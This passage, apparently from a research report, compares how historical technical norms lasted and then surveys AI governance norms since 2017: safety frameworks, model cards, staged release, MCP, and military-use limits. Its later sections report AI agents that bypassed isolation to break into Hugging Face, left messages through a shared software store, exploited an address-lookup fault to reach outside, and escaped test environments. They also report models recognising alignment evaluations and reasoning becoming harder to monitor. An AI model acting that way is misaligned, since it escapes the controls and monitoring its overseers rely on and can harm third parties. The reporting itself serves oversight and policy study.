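The three views disagreed first about whether a norm would have arisen anyway. Most of the nine lasting norms would probably have had a close equivalent without the people who set them, because others were already working on the same problem. This favours the view that circumstances decide. Circumstances usually did less to fix the exact content, such as the number 60 or the format of robots.txt, so the founders' view explains that better.

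Much of that content hardly matters, though, including the choice between 50 and 60 cycles. Founders' choices mattered more when they settled who would own something or who would make decisions. Hoover's opposition to privately owned wavelengths and the campaign by Insull's circle for private power companies probably affected who held money and power for decades.

The evidence on norms that cost their followers money favours the organisational view. Four of the 16 norms closed off a main source of income, and only the BBC's survived, which came with a legal ban and a replacement income. CERN also gave up possible income from the web, but it couldn't reverse that decision, so its case doesn't show that conviction alone can sustain a costly norm.

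The evidence on why norms change meaning is mixed. American regulators reinterpreted "the public interest" several times as the people in charge changed, which supports the organisational view. But publishers used robots.txt to keep AI companies out in response to the economics of the web, which supports the view that circumstances determine what a norm means.

Whether a norm needs an enforcer depends on its type. Order on the American airwaves broke down soon after Hoover lost his authority in 1926, which is what the organisational view predicts for a norm that restrains people. Europe's 50-cycle standard for electricity, however, spread without an enforcer. Japan would be unlikely to choose two frequencies if it were starting again, but it still uses both because of early equipment purchases, though the buyers did not plan this.

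### How the choice of cases can mislead

These 16 norms are on the list because people remember and have written about them. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly such lists can mislead. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies, including Taiwan and Brazil, noticed that all five governments controlled organised labour, and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored labour repression in a much larger group of developing countries and found it was just as common in the slow-growing ones.

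All nine lasting norms came early, but so did four of the seven that failed. Anyone who studied only the lasting norms could wrongly conclude that being early is enough. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, warns that this problem matters even to researchers who don't care whether their findings generalise.

The table is more useful for including seven failures, but they are all famous ones. Nine of the 13 early norms survived, or 69 per cent. If nine more early failures had been forgotten for each one listed, the true figure would be 9 of 49, or 18 per cent. A founder therefore can't use the table to estimate how likely a new norm is to last. The comparison between conditions may be sounder, but only if forgotten failures resemble remembered ones. The table understates how much backing matters if most forgotten failures had no backer, and overstates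 it if many had one.

Jaime Sevilla, replying to rosehadshar's *What pieces of ~historical research have been action-guiding for you* (2022), says that failed social movements are harder to find than successful ones and suggests that a young researcher collect some. Citation counts are a poor substitute for such a collection because they don't reliably show which standards are in use. Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, found that a 1998 document had 982 citations and was still often cited, although another document had replaced it in 2000. A 2018 standard that both Firefox and Chrome had adopted had only one citation.

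The marks are also open to doubt, because whoever fills in such a table already knows which norms lasted. A careful observer in 1982 might have marked the NSA's review as backed, since the agency was rich and powerful, and might have marked the custom against advertising on the ARPANET the same way, since the network's managers could cut people off. With those two marks changed, the rule predicts 13 outcomes correctly instead of 15.

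Whether a norm seems to have lasted also depends on when someone judges it. Geddes describes a study of Chilean inflation that ended in 1961, when the rate had fallen to 10 per cent from 84 per cent six years earlier. The study suggested that Chileans would learn to control inflation, but the low rates turned out to be unusual. Similarly, anyone writing in 1993 would have counted the ban on mass advertising online as a 15-year success.

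Sixteen cases are also too few for six conditions. The political scientist Rihoux (2016) recommends at least three cases per condition, and preferably as many cases as possible combinations of conditions. Six conditions therefore require at least 18 cases, and preferably 64. The 16 norms fill only 11 of the 64 combinations.

With so many conditions to choose from, some rule may fit by luck. If nine of the 16 norms had survived at random, the rule about early norms would have had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of fitting at least 15 of them. But 60 rules have the same form, in which each requires one condition and either of two others. The chance that at least one of them would fit this well could be as high as 5 per cent, and would be higher if we also tried rules of other forms.

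The cases are also not independent. American officials applied the language of public utilities to radio, so the power commissions and the broadcasting licences are partly one case counted twice. *Comparative politics and the comparative method* calls this Galton's problem, where two places may look alike only because one learned from the other.

Twelve of the 16 norms are also mainly American, and most of the evidence comes from American sources. The United States left broadcasting and most electricity to private companies, which made income a frequent reason to break a norm. Countries where a post office or a city ran the service may have lost norms for different reasons, such as a change of government. McQuistin and colleagues had a similar limitation. They found slightly lower deployment for standards with an author in Asia, but only 17 of their standards had one, and they thought their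 data might favour North America and Europe.

### A study that would do better

A better study would start with proposals rather than successes. Reports from the founding conferences are a good source because they record what people wanted before anyone knew what would last. Researchers could take every recommendation from meetings such as the radio conferences in Berlin (1906) and Washington (1922), Asilomar and Bermuda, and track each one for at least 20 years. They should also include conferences on technologies that never spread widely, such as hydrogen fuel cells.

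In a comment on MichaelA's *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate* (2020), the researcher Jamie Harris says William MacAskill suggested looking for times when people knew what they wanted to change, then checking whether they managed it. Harris proposed making a long list of possible turning points in history and choosing a representative set. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated case comparisons and found that some rules for selecting cases are much more reliable than others.

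Counting each recommendation separately would also avoid treating a package with mixed results as one success or failure. OSI as a whole failed, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that X.509, a standard for digital certificates derived from OSI, is still a foundation of internet security. Counting this way would also produce more close pairs like the two radio rules of 1922.

To limit hindsight bias, one team should mark the conditions using only documents from the first year or two, with the later history hidden. Another team should judge survival at fixed dates, say after 10, 20 and 40 years. Both should work from written definitions, and the researchers should publish their main predictions before combining the results.

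Such a study could be fairly small. If 70 per cent of backed recommendations survived and 40 per cent of the others did, a sample of about 42 of each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. In practice the study would need more, because recommendations from the same meeting often succeed or fail together.

Searching conferences would still miss norms that nobody proposed at one, including robots.txt and the 60-cycle supply. For the internet, Huitema suggests picking perhaps 20 abandoned drafts at random from a given year and finding out why their authors gave up. IETF contributors submitted 7,547 drafts in 2020, according to McQuistin and colleagues, and only 309 RFCs appeared that year, though many of the drafts were revisions of the same proposal. For electricity in the 1890s, manufacturers' catalogues might serve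 the same purpose, since they would list frequencies that are now forgotten.

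## AI norms set by small groups since 2017, and what has become of them

In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss what their work might do to society. According to Powell (2023) in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, the risks they listed included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and cut-throat international competition. But John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought it was "too early to speculate", and the group put off any action until machines were more capable. Powell finds this excuse disingenuous, since the group was happy to make forecasts, and thinks threats to their funding were part of the reason for the delay.

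A more determined effort to set AI norms began in 2017. The norms it produced are too new to count as lasting, so for now we can only ask whether each one has entered law, whether rivals have adopted it, and whether it has survived after the people who wrote it have left.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and company leaders to the conference centre that the biologists had used in 1975. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed (Blue and Hogan, *Getting democracy wrong*, 2024). They include cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on AI systems designed to improve themselves.

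The principles do not define corner-cutting or strict control, so it is hard to show that anyone has broken them. Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague. They also extend to them Hurlbut's objection to the 1975 conference, which was that experts had framed the question. They describe a meeting in 2000 that several organisers of the 1975 conference attended. Its participants concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because so many scientists now had commercial interests. AI researchers had at least as many commercial interests by 2017.

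California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2018, but only in a resolution with no legal force. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited them in an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Most heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the letter, whereas the biologists with the most to lose from a pause in 1974 had signed the call for one.

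The principles helped set the agenda for the many AI ethics statements that followed, and people now use them mainly as a text to quote.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. It first released a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI wanted time to look for misuse at each step, and hoped other laboratories would do the same.

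Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected a publicity stunt. Delaying the release could also work only if nobody else built the same model. That August, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. When OpenAI released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. So the episode can't show whether the caution prevented harm or was unnecessary.

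OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2, but it kept its successor, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access to it. The norm of limiting access had become a way to make money as well as a precaution, which probably explains why rivals adopted it so readily. Two of the people who had defended the GPT-2 decision, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, left to help found Anthropic, which also keeps its models on computers it controls.

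In 2026 the main question is who gets access first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners before everyone else. OpenAI also limits its strongest cyber defence and biology capabilities to people it has vetted. Staged release is common among frontier companies but has never been universal. Meta, several Chinese companies and OpenAI itself have published models that anyone can download.

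### From model cards to system cards

In 2018, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a short document with each trained model. It would state the model's purpose, its training data, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their examples, for a program that detects smiles, listed separate error rates for younger and older men and women, because a single average could hide frequent failures for one group.

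Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. The company fired Mitchell two months later. Google kept publishing model cards after the norm's best-known authors had left, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, made the cards a standard part of its pages.

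OpenAI and others later used the term "system card" for a longer report covering a model together with its safeguards. The GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, dealt largely with dangerous abilities, such as giving advice on weapons, and with what OpenAI had done to limit them. OpenAI refused to describe the data GPT-4 had learned from, citing competition as well as safety, so the longer report left out a topic that the original form had included.

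Companies have sometimes published model cards or system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to publish a report with each new model, which they can include in a model card or system card. Few other norms begun since 2017 have entered law so directly.

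### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both proposed the idea in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". If tests showed that a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to protect the model better against theft and misuse, and stop training more powerful models until it had done so.

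This made agreement easier, much as the biologists' graded containment had. People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it did. A promise about the future is also easy to make, because it requires no restraint until a test comes back positive.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a 27-page Preparedness Framework. Aleksander Madry, the company's head of preparedness, told Axios at the launch, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish one by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. By 2025, nine companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, had policies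 with thresholds for dangerous abilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR also found substantial differences between them. For example, Nvidia and Cohere put more emphasis on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophes.

Legislators then made the practice mandatory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the large companies that train the most capable models to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for a similar framework.

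However, SB 53 lets companies decide most of what their safety frameworks contain. A developer chooses its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The state can punish a company for breaking its current promise but not for replacing it with a weaker one. In effect, California has made the governance norm, that a developer must state its limits in public, a legal requirement and left the restraint norm to the developers.

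In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The company said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. A company that keeps two documents can revise the voluntary one with less risk of breaking a legal duty.

### What the companies kept and dropped

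The promise to stop has weakened most. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of catastrophic risk. The revised *Preparedness Framework* still bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards are also required during development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

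Anthropic went further in February 2026, when TIME reported that it had dropped its commitment to halt training unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It kept its tests and added regular public reports on risk. This is roughly what we would expect from the example of the two radio stations.

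Madry stopped leading OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 to become what he called an intern on a health team, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to a summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

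OpenAI was still using the framework after the team had gone. On 7 August it had decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it tightened its monitoring as a result. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical in that category. The top threshold has therefore prompted more precautions but hasn't kept such models off the market.

### Published accounts of a model's character

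Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a description of how their models ought to behave. In 2023 Anthropic released a list of principles it used to train its model Claude, some drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and called it a constitution. Claude compared pairs of draft answers against the principles, and Anthropic trained it towards the better ones. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, written under the lead of Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic. The new document gives reasons for its values so that Claude can apply them to unforeseen cases.

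OpenAI published its first Model Spec, which resembles a rulebook, in May 2024. It ranks instructions by their source, so a business using the model can't override OpenAI's rules and an ordinary user can't override the business's. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped write it, left the company three months later, and OpenAI has continued to revise the document.

Publishing such a text helps outsiders tell whether a model that flatters its users is doing what the company intended or whether the company made a mistake. Publication requires little of the company and doesn't prove that the model behaves as described. The practice has spread less than model cards have, though European regulation has partly adopted it. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code must describe to regulators how they intend a model to operate, including which principles it should follow and how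 it should rank them, but they don't have to make that description public.

Survival would also mean different things for the two documents. A later owner could keep the name of Anthropic's constitution but change the values in it, as officials kept the phrase "the public interest" but changed its meaning. But old copies of the constitution remain online, and anyone can compare them with a new version.

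### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many recent models write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. If a model plans to cheat on a task, it may write the plan down, and a person or another program can catch it. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 others, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several research groups, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called this kind of monitoring a new but fragile opportunity. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train models.

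The opportunity is fragile because companies can destroy it without meaning to. If they penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them. A design that reasons in numbers instead of words might run more efficiently but leave no readable reasoning. A company that gives up such a design while its rivals adopt it could fall behind, so keeping reasoning readable is a restraint norm. Breaches are hard for outsiders to see because most companies don't show the full reasoning.

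Korbak and Balesni both joined OpenAI, which later fired them and their colleague Jasmine Wang. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, published after they were fired, the three write that the monitorability of frontier models "is degrading". Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra models. The three also quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

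The request to measure it has had more success. OpenAI now assesses how easy a model is to monitor during training and before release. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis dated 1 December, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, for limits that all developers would share. They want the earliest check to be on how well people can monitor a model, but they haven't said what score would pass. So within two months of dismissing two of the norm's main authors, OpenAI was proposing to make a version of it binding on its competitors. That is a good sign for the idea, though measuring how easy models are to monitor doesn't stop them from becoming harder to monitor.

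### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had designed it as a common way for AI systems to use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Connecting ten AI applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connections without a standard, but it takes only 110 implementations of a shared protocol, because each application and each tool needs to support it only once.

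OpenAI said in March 2025 that it would support MCP, a protocol from its rival Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed within weeks. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation that OpenAI co-founded under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. The companies did this without any government asking them to and without having to give up income.

Timing also helped MCP. OpenAI had launched plugins for ChatGPT in 2023 but closed them the following year, so there was no large installed base to displace. So many programmers were writing the same connections by hand that someone would almost certainly have produced a similar standard soon, and MCP's designers probably determined little more than its details.

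The first version of MCP had no standard way for a tool to check who was asking to use it, and the designers added one in 2025. The early internet's engineers also connected systems first and secured them later. MCP has spread to rivals faster than any of the safety norms, but companies have to do much less to follow it.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never planned to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how agents that should have been isolated from one another used a shared software store to leave messages and reach the internet.

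Most safety frameworks had focused on what could go wrong after a model's release, but this model caused damage while it was still in the laboratory. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks were now appearing during development. AISI offered to help write best practice and said it was not trying to impose requirements.

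On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company had also extended its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which, Axios notes, dated from 2023. Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

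On 20 September an OpenAI research agent found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. After the incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

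OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out the resulting rules. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's good behaviour to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. After the first review, employees can use the model with internet access, internal messages and the company's source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company did not claim its barriers were impossible to breach.

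These pauses are the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will make a real sacrifice for safety. But they were short and followed a public embarrassment. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reason to reassure investors and governments. In November California's attorney general sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. We can't yet tell whether OpenAI would pause again without such pressure.

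OpenAI has also called for shared rules. In their December proposal, Altman and Brockman argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and that shared rules would make the decision to hold back easier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, contains another candidate for such a rule. The company wants developers to write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It describes the full standard, borrowed from industries such as aviation, as something to work towards.

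### Three dismissals and the outside evaluators

Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. According to the letter, she also coined "pacing", the industry's preferred word for slowing down, which 394 OpenAI employees endorsed in a petition. The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni became public on 1 October, three days after OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the decision to the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team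 members*).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident independently. He says that a manager told him, though not in writing, that the company was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about Astra to the press.

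Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the company hasn't published its evidence. The researchers' own account suggests that unsettled rules contributed to the conflict. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during it. Cooperation with outside evaluators had grown out of informal trust between people who often knew one another. Balesni, for instance, had been a founding member of Apollo Research, one of the groups that test OpenAI's models. Such informal rules put employees at risk if the company later takes a stricter view.

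The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce as its first "embedded assessors", who will examine safety work from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that this fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors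 can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Outside evaluation has continued despite the loss of the people who ran much of it at OpenAI, and it now has written procedures. But it has become harder for employees to raise worries privately with evaluators, who often learn what to look for that way. California's law protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people in the company, but this does not cover a conversation with METR. The practice is still spreading to OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic has said it will set up a similar programme, and in November METR published a critical assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

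### Limits on military use

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025. OpenAI had dropped its explicit ban on military uses a year earlier. By 2026 Anthropic probably had the strictest remaining limits of any leading American AI company, and they were narrow. It was already working with the military, but wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

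The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which discourages other military contractors from using its products. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits, but critics doubted that the wording would constrain the government much.

Courts have disagreed about the designations. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still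 stood in mid-November.

That reasoning could apply well beyond this contract. A developer that wants to enforce limits on how customers use a model needs some continuing control over it, and the court has allowed the government to treat such control as a danger. Anthropic has kept to its limits despite considerable expense and punishment by a powerful customer. No other norm set since 2017 has faced as hard a test. But Anthropic's persistence has not yet persuaded the government to accept the rule, and a limit that only one supplier enforces does little to stop a buyer who can use another supplier.

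### Government access before release

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The arrangement was voluntary. It gave companies free expertise and let officials examine the models early.

An American executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could get access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that the result was licensing in practice.

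Early access therefore has a much stronger backer than in 2023, and a company that refuses it now has reason to expect trouble. The purpose of that access is less settled. The British testers began by looking for dangerous abilities and usually published something about what they found. In early November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework, so outsiders can't tell what officials test for or why they might hold a model back.

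## Whether the conditions for lasting norms hold for advanced AI

In the older technologies, norms usually lasted if people set them early and either gained by following them or answered to someone who could pay or punish them. The outlook for AI norms varies widely. Standards for connecting software to models meet most of the six conditions, but promises to hold back development meet very few.

### Norms that pay for themselves

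Coordination norms are spreading in AI without much help. Two examples are MCP and the format in which programs send requests to OpenAI's models. Some rivals' services now accept that format too. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot with a command that works for any service that accepts the format. The command needed only Moonshot's web address, an access key and the model's name. Customers can try Moonshot's model without rewriting their software, so Moonshot gains by accepting a rival's format and nobody has to enforce it.

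The same convenience makes restraint harder. If a developer takes a precaution that makes its model slower, more expensive or less capable, many customers can switch to a competitor by changing a few lines of code. Moonshot, one such competitor, charged as much as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Revenue and rivalry

Publishing a system card or a safety framework takes staff time but gives up no sales. Holding back a finished model delays income, and a company that pauses training may lose customers to one that doesn't.

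Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August and attribute its growth to coding and similar work. They think two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same tasks. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. If such models stay close to the best at a fraction of the cost, frontier developers' profit margins could collapse, leaving them less to spend on precautions.

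The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) observes drily in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the leading American companies call for AI development to slow down while taking turns to release the strongest model. OpenAI and Anthropic released major models in September, and Google followed in October.

Moonshot provides some evidence on the other side. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's unusually frank account of how it reduced the model's ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing the weights. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, while its predecessor had scored 33. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. This was real restraint by a company under heavy competitive pressure, but it cost Moonshot little revenue, since few paying customers need a model that writes attacks.

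### How long it will still be early

More than a billion people use AI, and businesses have built software and working habits around it. It is already rather late to set rules on how chatbots treat their users or how crawlers treat websites. But companies replace their models every few months, so very little of this software and few of these habits depend on any one model. By contrast, a generator that ran at the wrong frequency could delay a town's switch to the standard one for 30 years. People can still set norms early for AI systems that do AI research with little supervision, because the practice has barely begun.

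In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a rough estimate of how long that may remain true. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than swap for the world's best human researchers, even if keeping it meant losing all its human researchers. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

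Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. From this they calculate that AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model.

Biologists took two years to get from their 1974 letter to the NIH guidelines, and Congress took five years to turn the radio conference's public-interest principle into law. If the forecast is right, anyone who wants rules in place before automated AI research starts has about a year to establish them.

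The forecast may well be wrong, because it changed a great deal in response to a single report. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the bottom of that range AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress than was measured. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had reached about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Even at that pace, the window would last only a few years.

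### Precise rules and willing backers

AI offers a new way to make a rule usable, because a developer can train a model to apply written principles directly. *Living constitutions* (2026) draws on constitutional theory to warn that such texts lose their function if they are too fluid and eventually misrepresent the society they are meant to represent if they are too rigid. Someone therefore has to keep revising them, and at present that is usually the company that sells the model.

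Norms about development are much vaguer. Developers have not agreed on how readable a model's reasoning must be, or how much risk should stop a training run. Without agreed numbers, officials would have to decide each case, as they did with radio licences.

Disclosure norms have the strongest backing, because California can punish a large developer that fails to publish a framework or breaks the one it published. Britain's AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the industry-wide risk of people losing control of AI. AISI and METR can publish their findings, but neither can fine a developer or pay it to wait.

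The American government could do both, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily. But it also wants American companies to win. In September, when worries about safety dominated public discussion of AI, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). A government that sees AI as a race may back secrecy or early access for its own officials long before it backs a general limit on what companies build.

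### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a receiver could tell whether a radio station carried advertisements. Outsiders can also tell whether an AI developer has published a system card, and they can examine an open-weight model directly. But many of the proposed restraints would apply to how a company trains its models and what it does with them before release, which outsiders can't see.

Testing a finished model is also becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In 96 per cent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

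Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but in only 0.5 per cent of tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in (0.96 × 0.5) + (0.04 × 5) = 0.68 per cent of cases, about a seventh of the true rate. A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, but outsiders can't easily check this because they would need a test that the model doesn't recognise.

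In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and could not resume most of its testing until the end of September, after tightening its controls. When a norm relies on a few expert testers, violations can therefore become much harder to see for weeks at a time.

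### A lead of three months

The 24-hour rule for human DNA sequences failed once thousands of laboratories had to follow it. AI has a similar problem, because anyone with enough computers can run an open-weight model.

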